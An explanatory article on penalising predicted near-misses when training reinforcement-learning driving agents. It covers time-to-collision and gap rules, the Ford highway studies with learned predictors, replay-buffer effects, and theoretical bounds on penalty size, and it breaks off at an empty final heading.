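# Penalising predicted near-misses: model lookahead in reinforcement learning for driving

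## How a driving agent learns from reward, and what a predicted near-miss is

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number as its reward, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. In research on self-driving cars, the agent usually controls one simulated car, the ego vehicle, among others that it cannot control. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed around 100 studies that used the driving simulator CARLA. More than 80% relied on model-free methods, in which the agent learns from what happens to it without a model of how the traffic will develop, and so has no explicit means of looking ahead.

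A smaller line of work adds such a model and penalises the agent as soon as the model predicts a collision or near-miss within the next few steps. Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, as part of a project that Ford funded. They argued that the early penalty would prevent collisions and speed up learning.

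### The basic terms in one highway scene

Suppose the ego vehicle is in the middle lane of a three-lane highway, driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The car ahead is doing 20 m/s and is 40 m away. The agent makes a decision every half second.

The state is the description of the scene that the agent receives at each step. Baheri and colleagues use twenty numbers: the distances and relative speeds of up to six surrounding cars, plus the ego vehicle's speed and position across the road. Here only two of them matter much, the gap of 40 m and the closing speed of 10 m/s. The actions are what the agent can do, such as keep its speed, accelerate, brake, brake hard or change lane. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state.

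The agent receives a reward after each action. *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev, 2019), an earlier Ford study, used a reward whose highest possible value is zero. Its speed term, exp(−(v − 30)²/10) − 1, is zero at 30 m/s and approaches −1 as the speed v moves away from that. Similar terms cover the position in the lane and any gap shorter than 40 m. The scene above gets the highest possible reward, because the ego vehicle is at the right speed and in the right lane with a gap of exactly 40 m, even though it is four seconds away from a crash. Half a second of ordinary braking would slow the ego vehicle to 29 m/s and lower the speed term by about 0.1, so an agent that maximised only the next reward would maintain its speed.

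That is why the agent maximises a sum of rewards over time. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to how far off it is. At 0.9, the value in both Ford studies, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking that action there. An agent with accurate Q-values can simply pick the action with the highest one, without looking any further ahead.

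The difficulty lies in getting them accurate. In Q-learning, the family of methods behind both Ford studies, the agent nudges its estimate for the action it has just taken towards a target:

target = reward + discount factor × (highest Q-value available in the next state)

The temporal-difference error is the difference between the target and the old estimate. Each update uses information from only one step ahead, so information about a distant event passes backwards one state at a time.

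### Why the agent learns slowly from crashes alone

The simplest safety reward is zero until the ego vehicle hits something and a large negative number when it does. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, cite a dozen driving studies that use it. They point out that a drive with many near-misses but no collision scores the same as a careful one.

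Suppose a crash in the highway scene gives a reward of −100 and there are no other rewards. If neither car changes speed, the ego vehicle reaches the other's bumper after eight steps. The first time this happens, the agent lowers its Q-value only for the last action, which was to keep its speed at a gap of 5 m. The Q-value of the action before that doesn't drop, because its target uses the highest Q-value in the next state, and at 5 m the agent may not yet have tried braking. It has to try that too, and crash again, before the penalty can lower the earlier action's Q-value.

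A car can be in an irrecoverable state, where it has not yet crashed but no available action will prevent the crash. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the braking that a following car needs. When the car ahead holds its speed, this is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap. The hardest braking that Nageshrao and colleagues allow is 4 m/s², which takes 12.5 m to remove a closing speed of 10 m/s. At that closing speed, an ego vehicle 10 m from the car ahead cannot brake in time. Changing lanes would not prevent the crash either, because it takes five seconds in their simulator. The last decision that could have prevented the crash came at 15 m. The agent cannot learn this until it has learned that the crash is unavoidable from every later state. Discounting also reduces the 100-point penalty to 48 points by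 the time it counts against the decision at 40 m.

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats this delay and sparsity as separate problems. It calls a task sparse when the outcome hardly varies with the agent's actions except in a few rare cases. Crashes involve both problems. The survey also notes that most methods use recency as a guide and give the most credit or blame to whatever the agent did last. Before a crash, that may well have been hard braking, which was the right action taken too late. *SpikeCredit* (2026) still describes sparse rewards as a fundamental challenge, since many different step-by-step explanations fit the same final outcome.

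Safety-critical events are rare, which makes the learning signal noisy as well as infrequent. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put human-level driving at about one fatal event per 100 million miles. They then consider a learner that uses a batch of driving data to estimate the direction in which to adjust its network. If only a fraction ρ of the samples carries any information about safety, the variance of that estimate is at least 1/ρ times what it would be from the informative samples alone. With one useful sample in a million, the variance is at least a million times as large. The result assumes that the noise is equally large in critical and ordinary samples, which they consider reasonable early in training. They add that even plentiful crash records would not be enough, because the learner also needs near-misses to show which actions prevented a crash.

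In a simulator, a beginner crashes all the time, but crashes become rare as the agent improves, and this can undo what it has learned. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, describe what happens to an agent that relearns from a store of recent experience. Once it avoids crashes, uneventful driving replaces the old crashes in the store. Further training then erases what the network learned from them, and nothing stops the policy from drifting back to the behaviour that caused them. A larger crash penalty does not help, since it leaves the store along with the crash.

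### What counts as a near-miss

A near-miss is an encounter without contact in which some safety margin breaks. Driving researchers mostly use three margins.

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would collide if they moved as a motion model predicts. If both stay in one lane at constant speed, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed, which is 40 / 10 = 4 s in the highway scene. Time headway is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the current position of the car ahead, whatever that car's speed. In the same scene it is 40 / 30, or about 1.33 s. The third margin is a minimum gap in metres.

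These measures can disagree badly. If one car follows another 10 m behind, both at 30 m/s, the headway is a third of a second but the TTC is infinite. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer to base rewards on TTC because a small TTC means the situation needs an immediate response, while a small gap or headway may not. That seems right for a steady queue of traffic, though it leaves out the danger to the second car if the first one brakes. Westhofen and colleagues find TTC well suited to one car following another, but at an intersection the constant-speed version is infinite in many scenes, because it counts a collision only if both vehicles would reach the same point at the same instant.

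Nageshrao and colleagues combine a time and a distance in one rule, which Baheri and colleagues also adopt. The gap, minus a minimum time multiplied by the closing speed, must exceed a minimum distance. With 2 s and 8 m as illustrative values, the highway scene develops like this if both cars hold their speed:

| Step | Time (s) | Gap (m) | TTC (s) | Headway (s) | Braking needed (m/s²) | Gap minus 2 s × closing speed (m) |
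|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 40 | 4.0 | 1.33 | 1.3 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 35 | 3.5 | 1.17 | 1.4 | 15 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 30 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 1.7 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 3.3 | −5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 5.0 | −10 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 10.0 | −15 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | crash | −20 |

The last column has to stay above 8. It does so now and for the next two steps, but not at the third. An agent is therefore penalised for holding its current speed at 40 m if it predicts three steps ahead, but not if it predicts only two.

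When a scene counts as a near-miss depends on the thresholds. Nageshrao and colleagues actually use 3 s and 15 m, and with those values the highway scene breaks the rule immediately, without any lookahead (40 − 30 = 10 m, which is less than 15 m). *AgentDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving scenarios for testing AI systems, sets the near-miss threshold at a TTC of 1.0 s and counts anything below 0.5 s as unsafe. The scene does not reach 1.0 s until the sixth step, when braking at 4 m/s² is no longer enough. The two published definitions therefore flag the same four-second scene three seconds apart. Whether either kind of near-miss indicates crash risk on real roads is a separate empirical question.

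### Predict, test, penalise

In general, the agent picks an action, and a predictor generates the states that would follow over the horizon. A test, such as the gap rule, then checks each predicted state. If any state fails, the agent receives a negative reward for the action it picked.

In the highway scene, suppose the predictor assumes that the chosen action lasts half a second and that speeds then stay constant. Keeping speed fails the test at the third step, and accelerating at 2 m/s² fails at the second. Braking at 2 m/s² just passes, with 8.25 m left at the third step. The agent can therefore tell the three actions apart at 40 m without having crashed, and without waiting for a collision penalty to propagate back to that state.

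*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Density Network* (Baheri, 2020) replaces the ordinary reward with the penalty for a predicted near-miss, and the penalty becomes the whole learning target, as though the drive had ended there. Lipton and colleagues keep the ordinary reward and subtract an amount proportional to the predicted danger. Both are forms of reward shaping, which means adding terms to the reward to guide learning. Such terms can change which policy is best, unless they take a special form known as potential-based shaping.

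The predictor itself comes in four main kinds:

- **Constant-speed extrapolation.** This is the method behind the table, and it needs no training data. TTC is itself an extrapolation of this sort, so a penalty for a low TTC already contains a simple forecast, one in which nobody brakes, accelerates or turns.
- **A learned network that outputs future states.** Baheri and colleagues first trained an agent without lookahead and recorded its driving. They then trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, to predict future states from past states and actions. Baheri's 2020 version outputs three possible futures, and the penalty applies if any one of them breaks the rule. That should catch more real hazards, at the price of more penalties for futures that never arrive.
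- **A classifier that outputs a probability of danger.** The "fear model" of Lipton and colleagues estimates the chance of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. Whenever one occurs in training, the algorithm labels the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The classifier learns from equal shares of each, and keeps its own store of dangerous states so that they do not drop out. It predicts no positions or speeds, so there is nothing to run a gap rule on. The labels do the work of the test.
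- **Rollouts in a simulator.** Here the predictor plays the scene forward using equations of motion. Westhofen and colleagues describe a version that considers many possible manoeuvres by every road user, registers a collision whenever two vehicles' outlines overlap, and weights the results by how likely each manoeuvre is.

None of these methods fully solves the shortage of crash data. The fear model must be trained on catastrophes before it can recognise the states that precede them. The recurrent network can learn from uneventful driving because a hand-written rule defines danger, but its forecasts may be weakest in the unusual situations where a crash is likely. Constant-speed extrapolation needs no crash data because it simply assumes that speeds stay constant.

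### Input, reward or filter

A driving system can use the same prediction in three ways. It can pass the prediction to the policy as part of the state and let the agent learn what to do with it. It can turn the prediction into a term in the reward, which is the predictive penalty. Or it can use the prediction as a filter, checking each action the agent chooses and replacing it if it looks unsafe.

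After training, a policy that takes forecasts as input still needs them, and a filter has to run whenever the car drives. A predictive penalty acts only during training, so engineers can remove the predictor before deployment. This reduces the computation needed in the car, but it also means that no safeguard intervenes when the policy makes a mistake.

Real systems often mix these uses, which makes it harder to say what caused a good result. The safety check of Nageshrao and colleagues filters out actions that break the gap rule, and the system brakes or keeps its speed instead. The rejected action also goes into the agent's memory with a penalty, so the agent learns from it as well. In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) trained a policy for the middle car of three in an emergency stop. Their reward includes a penalty that grows as TTC falls. A separate filter plays the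 learned policy forward in a known model of the three cars, adds up the predicted harm, and switches to a simpler braking plan if that plan is predicted to do less harm. The state also comes close to containing a forecast, because it includes the braking actions of the other two cars, which follow a fixed pattern. Only the reward term in such a system is a predictive penalty.

### False alarms and missed hazards

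A predictor can raise a false alarm, which is a predicted collision or near-miss that would not have happened. In the highway scene, a constant-speed forecast would penalise the ego vehicle needlessly if the slower car were about to leave the lane. A predictor can also miss a real hazard. If both cars were travelling at 30 m/s and the one in front braked hard, the same forecast would have shown no danger until the braking began.

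Liu and Feng write that for a car on the road, a single missed hazard could be fatal, while too many false alarms make the car over-cautious. These errors have different effects when the prediction is used as a penalty in training. If the ordinary crash penalty stays in place, the agent can still learn from crashes when the predictor misses a hazard, but a false alarm teaches it that a safe state is dangerous. False alarms are also hard to limit when near-misses are rare. If one state in a million leads to a real near-miss, a predictor that wrongly flags one safe state in a thousand will produce about a thousand false alarms for every correct one. Near-misses are usually more common in simulated traffic, so the ratio in training should be less extreme.

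Even the penalty in the worked example may be a false alarm, because it assumes that the ego vehicle will keep its speed for another second and a half. A policy that would have braked hard half a second later, and so never broken the gap rule, receives the same penalty as one that would have driven into the car ahead. As the agent gets better at braking in time, more of its penalties will be false alarms, unless the predictor keeps up with the changing policy. The recurrent network of Baheri and colleagues did not, because they trained it only once, on recordings of an earlier agent. They named regular retraining as their next step.

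## The first highway experiments with a learned lookahead penalty

The learned lookahead penalty developed from a simpler safety check without a learned predictor. Nageshrao and colleagues trained their agent on a simulated three-lane loop, with up to 30 other cars starting within 250 m of the ego vehicle. On a busy highway, the agent's random actions early in training cause frequent crashes, and each crash resets the simulation. In their example, concrete blocks line the right-hand side of the highway, and the agent might have to hit them several times before it learns not to steer right from the rightmost lane.

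### The safety check and the collision buffer

To fix this, they checked each action against the gap rule, with thresholds of 3 s and 15 m, before the car carried it out. If the rule is violated and the ego vehicle is faster than the car ahead, the system discards the agent's choice of speed and uses the TTC to pick another. The car brakes hard at a TTC of 2 s or less, brakes normally between 2 and 3 s, and otherwise holds its speed. During a lane change, the system keeps applying the rule to the car ahead and to the nearest cars in the target lane, and steers back if the rule is violated partway.

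The gap rule depends on the current gap and closing speed, not on the agent's chosen action. The highway scene from the previous section already breaks this rule. Taken literally, the procedure would therefore reject an agent's choice to brake there and record it as unsafe, and the car would hold its speed because the TTC is still 4 s. A sensible implementation would allow the braking, but Nageshrao and colleagues don't describe such an exception.

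The agent also learns from the rejected action. Deep Q-learning agents store past steps in a buffer and train on small random batches from it. Nageshrao and colleagues split this buffer in two. The rejected action goes into a collision buffer with a collision penalty, and its next state stays blank because the car never took that action. The substitute action goes into a safe buffer with its actual result, unless it ends in a crash. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists this combination of a penalised original and a recorded substitute as one of four ways to learn from a replaced action. It suits Q-learning, which can learn from actions that its own policy did not choose.

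Without the check, the agent never learned a decent policy and always ended up crashing. Training with the check settled after about 2,000 of 10,000 episodes, each a simulated drive of up to 200 decisions. The average reward was then about −0.025 per decision, where zero is the best possible. The two buffers also worked slightly better than prioritised experience replay, a standard method that replays the most surprising experiences more often.

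Nageshrao and colleagues then left the check running after training, added each new rejection to the collision buffer and kept training the network. The number of interventions fell over another 30,000 episodes but never reached zero. The researchers suspected that this was because of the network's approximation errors and overly rigid safety rules.

### The 2019 algorithm, step by step

All three joined the follow-up study by Baheri and colleagues, which kept the hand-written check and added a learned predictor. They argued that fixed rules may miss a collision because other drivers behave in so many ways, and may also block a brief manoeuvre that would have been safe.

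The state shrank from 27 numbers to 20, of which 18 describe the surrounding cars. The distance and relative speed of six cars account for only 12 of those 18. The number of actions fell from 12 to 8, although four choices of speed and three of lane would again give 12 combinations. The paper doesn't name the other six numbers or list the eight actions, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess at both.

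The agent learns by double deep Q-learning. In ordinary Q-learning the same estimates both pick the best next action and value it, so an action whose value is too high by chance tends to win, and the error enters the target. The double version keeps a second, slower-changing copy of the network. The current network picks the next action and the slower copy values it:

target = reward + discount factor × (slow network's Q-value for the action that the current network prefers)

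The lookahead comes from the recurrent network that Baheri and colleagues fitted beforehand to an earlier agent's driving. It outputs the next k states, where k is the prediction horizon, and stays fixed while a new agent trains as follows:

1. The agent picks an action, usually the one with the highest Q-value and sometimes a random one.
2. The hand-written check tests it. If the action fails, it goes into the collision buffer with a large negative reward, and a safe action replaces it.
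3. The simulator carries out the action and returns the next state and the ordinary reward.
4. If the hand-written safety test now fails, the step goes into the collision buffer with the same penalty. Otherwise it goes into the safe buffer with its ordinary reward.
5. The recurrent network predicts the next k states.
6. The algorithm applies the gap rule to each predicted state. If any of them fails, it stores the step in the collision buffer with a second large negative reward, the predictive penalty.
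7. The algorithm draws a training batch, half from the safe buffer and half from the collision buffer.
8. It adjusts the Q-network to bring its estimates closer to the targets for that batch.

The predictor runs after the car has acted, so the lookahead cannot prevent a mistake on that step and can only make the agent less likely to repeat it. The lookahead also makes the gap rule depend on the agent's choice, because braking and accelerating lead to different predicted states.

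### Why a predicted near-miss counts as the end of the drive

The target for a sample from the safe buffer includes the value of the next state, while the target for a sample from the collision buffer is only the penalty, which is how Q-learning normally treats the last step of an episode. This is correct after a real crash, because the driving ends there. It also makes sense for an action that the check rejected, because no next state exists.

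The car keeps driving after a predicted near-miss, though. The algorithm stores the first predicted state with the penalty but never uses that state, because the target has no next-state term. If the penalty is −100, the target for holding speed at 40 m is immediately −100. The drawback is that, if near-misses and crashes carry equal penalties, a near-miss followed by ten minutes of smooth driving gets the same target as a fatal crash. All ordinary rewards in this setup are zero or negative, so a penalty that is too small could make a flagged action look better than driving on.

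A step that passes the check but fails the lookahead test is in both buffers, with a different target in each. A network trained to minimise squared error will learn an average of the two targets, weighted by how often training draws each copy. Suppose the ordinary target is −1, the collision target is about −100, and the safe buffer holds nine times as many records as the collision buffer. Since each buffer supplies half of every batch, training draws the collision copy nine times as often, and the average is about −90. With buffers of equal size, it would be about −50. The penalty that the agent effectively learns therefore depends on both the buffer sizes and the penalty set in the reward function, neither of which Baheri and colleagues publish.

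They name the intrinsic fear method of Lipton and colleagues, with its danger classifier, as the closest earlier work.

### From one predicted future to three

A single forecast describes traffic poorly when there are two possible outcomes. Suppose a car in the next lane has a 10% chance of cutting in. The gap ahead of the ego vehicle will be 12 m if it does and 60 m if it doesn't. A network trained to minimise squared error with a single prediction will output about 55 m, a gap that looks safe but occurs in neither case.

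Baheri addressed this in 2020 with a mixture density network, which outputs several bell-shaped probability distributions, each with its own centre, spread and weight. He used three, intending each to describe a different driving behaviour. If any one of them breaches the gap rule, the algorithm stores the step in the collision buffer with the full collision penalty.

In the example, the new predictor can represent the 12 m gap, so it detects a hazard that the averaged forecast misses. But nine times out of ten the other car stays where it is, and the penalty is a false alarm. Weighting the penalty by the mixture's weights could have reduced the effect of these false alarms. A Q-value is an average over possible outcomes, so a 10% chance of danger should contribute about a tenth of the penalty. The published algorithm doesn't use the weights in the penalty, so an unlikely future triggers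 as large a penalty as a near-certain one.

Checking more predicted futures can also raise the false-alarm rate. If each future wrongly flagged 5% of safe steps, and the errors were independent, the three together would flag about 14%. In practice the errors would overlap, so the increase would be smaller. But because a step is flagged when any one future fails, adding a future can never lower the rate if the existing forecasts stay the same. A three-future predictor could still produce fewer false alarms than the older network if its individual forecasts were much better. Baheri doesn't report how often either predictor was wrong, so we can't tell whether it did.

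He also changed the surrounding algorithm. The text still describes the gap rule as a condition to meet before the car acts, but the published steps no longer replace an unsafe action. Instead, they count a breach of the rule as an immediate collision. If the program followed those steps, the comparison with the 2019 results reflects this change as well as the new predictor.

### What the experiments measured

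| | Nageshrao and colleagues | Baheri and colleagues | Baheri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2019 | 2020 |
| Source of the safety signal | Gap rule on the current state | Gap rule, plus one predicted future | Gap rule, plus three predicted futures |
| Training episodes | 10,000 | 3,500 | 3,000 |
| Agents compared in training | With and without the check | No safety module; check only; check and lookahead | No predictor; one future; three futures |
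| Main test after training | Average speed as traffic gets denser | Collisions with 6 to 24 cars | Collisions with 6 to 24 cars |
| Test runs | Not stated | 3,000 | 3,000 |

In both lookahead studies, the researchers paused training every 100 episodes to measure the agent's reward. Baheri and colleagues report that the agent with lookahead earned more than the one with only the hand-written check. In the other study, Baheri reports that predicting three futures worked better than predicting one or using no predictor. Both papers conclude that lookahead speeds up learning, but the size of the speed-up is unknown because neither gives the number of episodes each agent needed to reach a given reward.

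Baheri and colleagues compare collisions between two finished policies, one trained with the hand-written check alone and the other with lookahead as well. They report "significantly fewer collisions" with lookahead, and more collisions for both policies as traffic gets denser. They show the counts only as bars on a chart whose axis runs from 0 to 30. They don't give a number for the reduction in the text or report a statistical test.

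It is unclear what collision rate the 30 collisions represent. The study covers 19 traffic densities, from 6 cars to 24. If each policy drove 3,000 times at every density, the rate is 1%. If the 3,000 runs were split across all the densities, each policy drove about 158 times at each one, and the rate is 19%. It is also unclear whether the hand-written check was still overriding actions during the test, which would affect how much of the result is due to the learned policy.

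### Other explanations for the improvement

Suppose the reduction in collisions was large. It still wouldn't follow that the predictions caused it, because the agents differed in other ways.

Lookahead also changes the make-up of the training batches. Every predicted near-miss adds a record to the collision buffer, which supplies half of each batch. That half then contains a different mix of situations, probably with many more from the seconds before trouble. The agent may have learned better simply because it practised on more varied dangerous scenes. Keeping a separate collision buffer may also have stopped it from forgetting old crashes, the problem that Lipton and colleagues described. Baheri and colleagues don't state whether the comparison agents used two buffers with equal sampling. If those agents didn't, the sampling method changed along with the penalty.

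The 2019 and 2020 studies both left out two agents that would have helped to separate these effects. One would have drawn half of each batch from a collision buffer that held only real breaches of the rule. The other would have received the predictive penalty but stored everything in a single buffer.

Greater caution could also account for some of the result, with no need for a learned predictor. Like TTC, the gap rule is already a constant-speed forecast. Applying it to a state several steps ahead, again at constant speed, is the same as increasing the minimum time:

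(gap − lookahead time × closing speed) − minimum time × closing speed = gap − (lookahead time + minimum time) × closing speed

Nageshrao and colleagues use one-second steps and a 3 s minimum, so looking two steps ahead is equivalent to a 5 s minimum. The recurrent network can add something only when it predicts changes in speed or lane. A fair comparison would penalise one agent for breaking a stricter gap rule and another for near-misses predicted by the network, with both penalties applied equally often. Without that comparison, it remains possible that the learned predictor contributed little to the results.

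Both studies also omit the penalty's size, the horizon k and the thresholds in the gap rule, which a reader would need to judge the penalty. The size alone could determine whether the agent ignores predicted near-misses or drives timidly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), by contrast, derives the size of its penalty from theory.

Luck also affects the results. Deep Q-learning starts from random network weights, explores at random and meets random traffic, so two runs of the same program can produce drivers of different quality. Nageshrao and colleagues plotted a confidence band over 200 training iterations. The lookahead studies report no spread across random seeds, the starting numbers that fix this randomness. Testing one finished policy 3,000 times can measure its collision rate quite well, but it can't show whether a second agent trained with lookahead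 would do as well.

### Predictions made under an earlier policy

The recurrent network receives the agent's latest action and predicts several states ahead. Those later states also depend on the ego vehicle's next actions, which the network isn't given and must infer from training data collected with an earlier agent. The penalty for an action therefore reflects the danger of taking it and then driving as the earlier agent would, when the current agent needs to know the danger of continuing with its own driving.

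The difference can change whether a decision is penalised in the highway scene, even under the milder gap rule of 2 s and 8 m. Holding speed for half a second at 40 m is penalised if the earlier agent would have kept holding it. If the current agent would instead brake at 4 m/s² from the first step onwards, the margin never drops below 14.5 m. A predictor that is perfectly accurate about the earlier agent could therefore still cause a safe decision to be penalised.

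The network can also miss hazards. The recorded agent had finished its training, while the new one begins by acting largely at random. Early on, the network may predict that the car will brake in time, as the recorded agent would have, when the new agent is about to accelerate. Missed hazards are therefore probably more common at the start of training than later. This is an inference from how the predictor works, as Baheri and colleagues didn't measure its errors at any stage.

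The harm depends on how much the two agents differ. If the earlier agent was reasonably good, its likely next actions are a tolerable guess at what the later one will do, and an action that passes the test at least leaves a safe way to continue. The assumed actions hardly matter over a horizon of one or two steps, but a longer horizon makes the forecast depend more on what the earlier agent would have done.

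A predictor trained only on a fully trained agent's driving may also do badly on the driving of an agent that has just started learning, regardless of whose future actions it assumes. *Live in the Moment* (2022), a study of learned models in reinforcement learning generally, found little overlap between the states and actions that an agent encounters at different points in its training. Even a model that had converged on all the past data did not become clearly better at predicting newly generated data.

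Baheri and colleagues proposed training the agent for about 100 episodes, retraining the predictor on the agent's latest driving, and repeating until both stabilised. The new data would add to the network's earlier training. The findings of *Live in the Moment* suggest that this might not be enough, because old driving would still influence the forecasts, and that recent data should get more weight. In the 2020 study, Baheri did not adopt the proposal and again trained the predictor in advance on another agent's driving.

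*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020), which also covers highway lane changes, avoids the mismatch. It estimates the cost of breaking a safety constraint over the next H steps under the current target policy, so the estimate changes as the agent learns. It uses the estimate to limit the agent's choice of actions rather than to penalise the reward. The same estimate could serve as a predictive penalty, though the agent would then be learning from a danger estimate that keeps changing.

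### Whether later work repeated the result

The 2020 study comes closest to repeating the 2019 experiment, but it isn't independent. Baheri was the first author of the earlier paper, and the preprint server flagged substantial text overlap between the two. No other group appears to have published a replication. The survey *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (2025) describes the 2019 method and credits it with improved safety, but adds no new evidence.

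*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hands control to a search-based planner when the predicted states become risky. The system uses its predictions to intervene during the drive, so it can't show whether a penalty in training would work.

Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) came closest to separating the effect of a penalty from that of the safety system around it, in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*. Their agent controls only the accelerator and brake, and tries to stay two seconds behind a single car. A "safety cage" forces it to brake when its time to collision (TTC) or headway gets too low. They trained one agent without the cage, one with it, and one with both the cage and a penalty of −0.1 whenever the agent breached the cage's limits. The penalty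 is mild, since the highest ordinary reward is about 1 per step.

All three agents eventually reached the same best reward, but the agent with the penalty got there first, ahead of the one with the cage alone. This supports the claim that a penalty for near-misses can speed up learning. Both caged agents had the same override, so the override can't explain the difference between them. The agent without a cage crashed 30 times in training, while the penalised agent never crashed. But the penalty here depends on the current TTC and headway, with no learned predictor or multi-step forecast, so the experiment can't show what those would add.

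The effect on the finished policy was small. Kuutti and colleagues switched the cage off and tested each agent in ten hours of simulated driving. Neither the agent trained without a cage nor the penalised one crashed. The penalised agent had a longer minimum time headway (1.69 s against 1.53 s) but a shorter minimum following distance (13.4 m against 15.3 m).

The difference was much larger with a smaller, deliberately untuned network. That agent crashed in all 120 test drives when trained without the cage, and never crashed when trained with it. However, the experiments didn't include a small network trained with the cage but no penalty, so the forced braking may explain most of the difference.

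## How large the penalty and how long the lookahead must be

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma derived a lower limit for the safety penalty. The limit depends on the range of ordinary rewards, the discount factor, and how many steps can pass before an unavoidable crash.

### Irrecoverable states and the horizon

Their illustration shows two cars approaching a pedestrian. One is in an irrecoverable state, so close and fast that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. The other still has room to stop, and an agent driving it can avoid ending up in the first car's position by looking several steps ahead. The engineer only has to specify which states count as violations, such as contact with a pedestrian. The algorithm has to learn which earlier states are irrecoverable, because that depends on how the car and the traffic move.

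The theory assumes a fixed number of steps, H, within which every irrecoverable state leads to a violation, whatever the agent does. This excludes an inevitable crash that the agent can put off indefinitely. A car's stopping time sets an upper limit on H. In the highway scene, braking at 4 m/s² removes a closing speed of 10 m/s in 2.5 s, so H is 5 at two decisions a second. If the obstacle were a stationary queue, the ego vehicle would need 7.5 s to stop from 30 m/s, and H would be 15.

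### The smallest penalty that is sure to be enough

In this theory a violation doesn't end the drive. The agent stays in the violating state for ever and receives −C at every step. Write r_max and r_min for the highest and lowest ordinary rewards, and γ for the discount factor. The proof compares the luckiest unsafe action with the unluckiest safe one. At best, an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps and then −C for ever:

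best unsafe total = (r_max × (1 − γ^H) − C × γ^H) / (1 − γ)

At worst, a safe action earns r_min for ever, which is worth r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action wins in every case if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

Above that limit, every safe action has a higher Q-value than every unsafe one, so the best policy never moves from a safe state into an irrecoverable one. For rewards between 0 and 1, the limits are:

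| Discount factor | H | C per step must exceed | Equivalent single penalty, C / (1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 193 | 1,930 |

The proof has a small error, because it starts H at the unsafe action, while in the assumption H starts at the irrecoverable state one step later. The exponent should be H + 1, which raises the 1.87 to 2.19.

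H counts decisions, not seconds, so five seconds is 10 steps at two decisions a second and 50 steps at ten. An engineer who goes from two decisions a second to ten and leaves the discount factor at 0.9 needs a penalty about a hundred times as large. Raising the discount factor to about 0.98 would bring the limit back to 1.87.

### What the limit means for the highway reward

The same argument gives a figure for the reward in the Ford studies, although none of these papers includes the calculation. If the reward is the sum of its three terms, for speed, lane position and gap, and each lies between −1 and 0, then every step earns between −3 and 0. At a discount factor of 0.9, the worst possible safe driving has a discounted return of −3 / (1 − 0.9) = −30.

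Suppose a crash ends the drive and the agent receives a single penalty. If the crash comes ten steps after the decision that made it unavoidable, discounting shrinks the penalty to about 35% of its size, so the penalty must exceed 30 / 0.35, or about 86, to outweigh the worst safe driving. A penalty applied when the model predicts the crash doesn't shrink, so it only has to exceed 30.

Below these limits, an agent may prefer ending the episode to driving on. For example, an agent that expects to lose 1 point per step and values its future at −10 would choose a predicted near-miss that ends the drive with a 5-point penalty.

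The figure of 30 is for the worst possible driver. The trained agent of Nageshrao and colleagues averaged a reward of about −0.025 per decision, which puts its future reward at about −0.25, so even a penalty of 1 would make continuing to drive the better option. The higher limit matters mostly early in training, when the agent drives badly and its Q-values are low as a result.

When rewards are positive, the agent instead has a reason to avoid any crash that would end them. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), where the ordinary reward was between 0 and 1, the agent learned to drive safely even with the collision penalty set to zero, as long as it received no reward after a collision. The paper credits its detailed reward for guiding the agent away from risks, but losing all later rewards after a crash also works like a penalty.

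### Why an earlier penalty can be smaller

The gap between 86 and 30 is an example of a more general result. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) studied systems without randomness in which failure follows within a limited time once it is unavoidable. They proved that any failure penalty above some finite size makes the best policy safe, and that this policy earns as much as any safe policy can. The penalty their formula prescribes grows exponentially with the time to failure, relative to how far ahead rewards still matter to the agent after discounting.

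They conclude that if one unavoidable failure state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. This supports predictive penalties, but only for states that really are irrecoverable. The driver can still recover from most near-misses, and penalising those can change which policy is best.

The penalty needed also depends on the ordinary reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When they rewarded the satellite only for reaching the target point, any positive penalty was enough. When they rewarded it for being near the target height at any speed, the penalty had to reach 111, because the satellite could collect rewards on its way to a crash. The speed term in the highway reward likewise lets a car collect rewards on its way to a crash.

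Although a very large penalty would work in theory, Massiani and colleagues advise against it because neural networks learn poorly from extreme values and the agent may stop exploring. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

### Planning with a model that may be wrong

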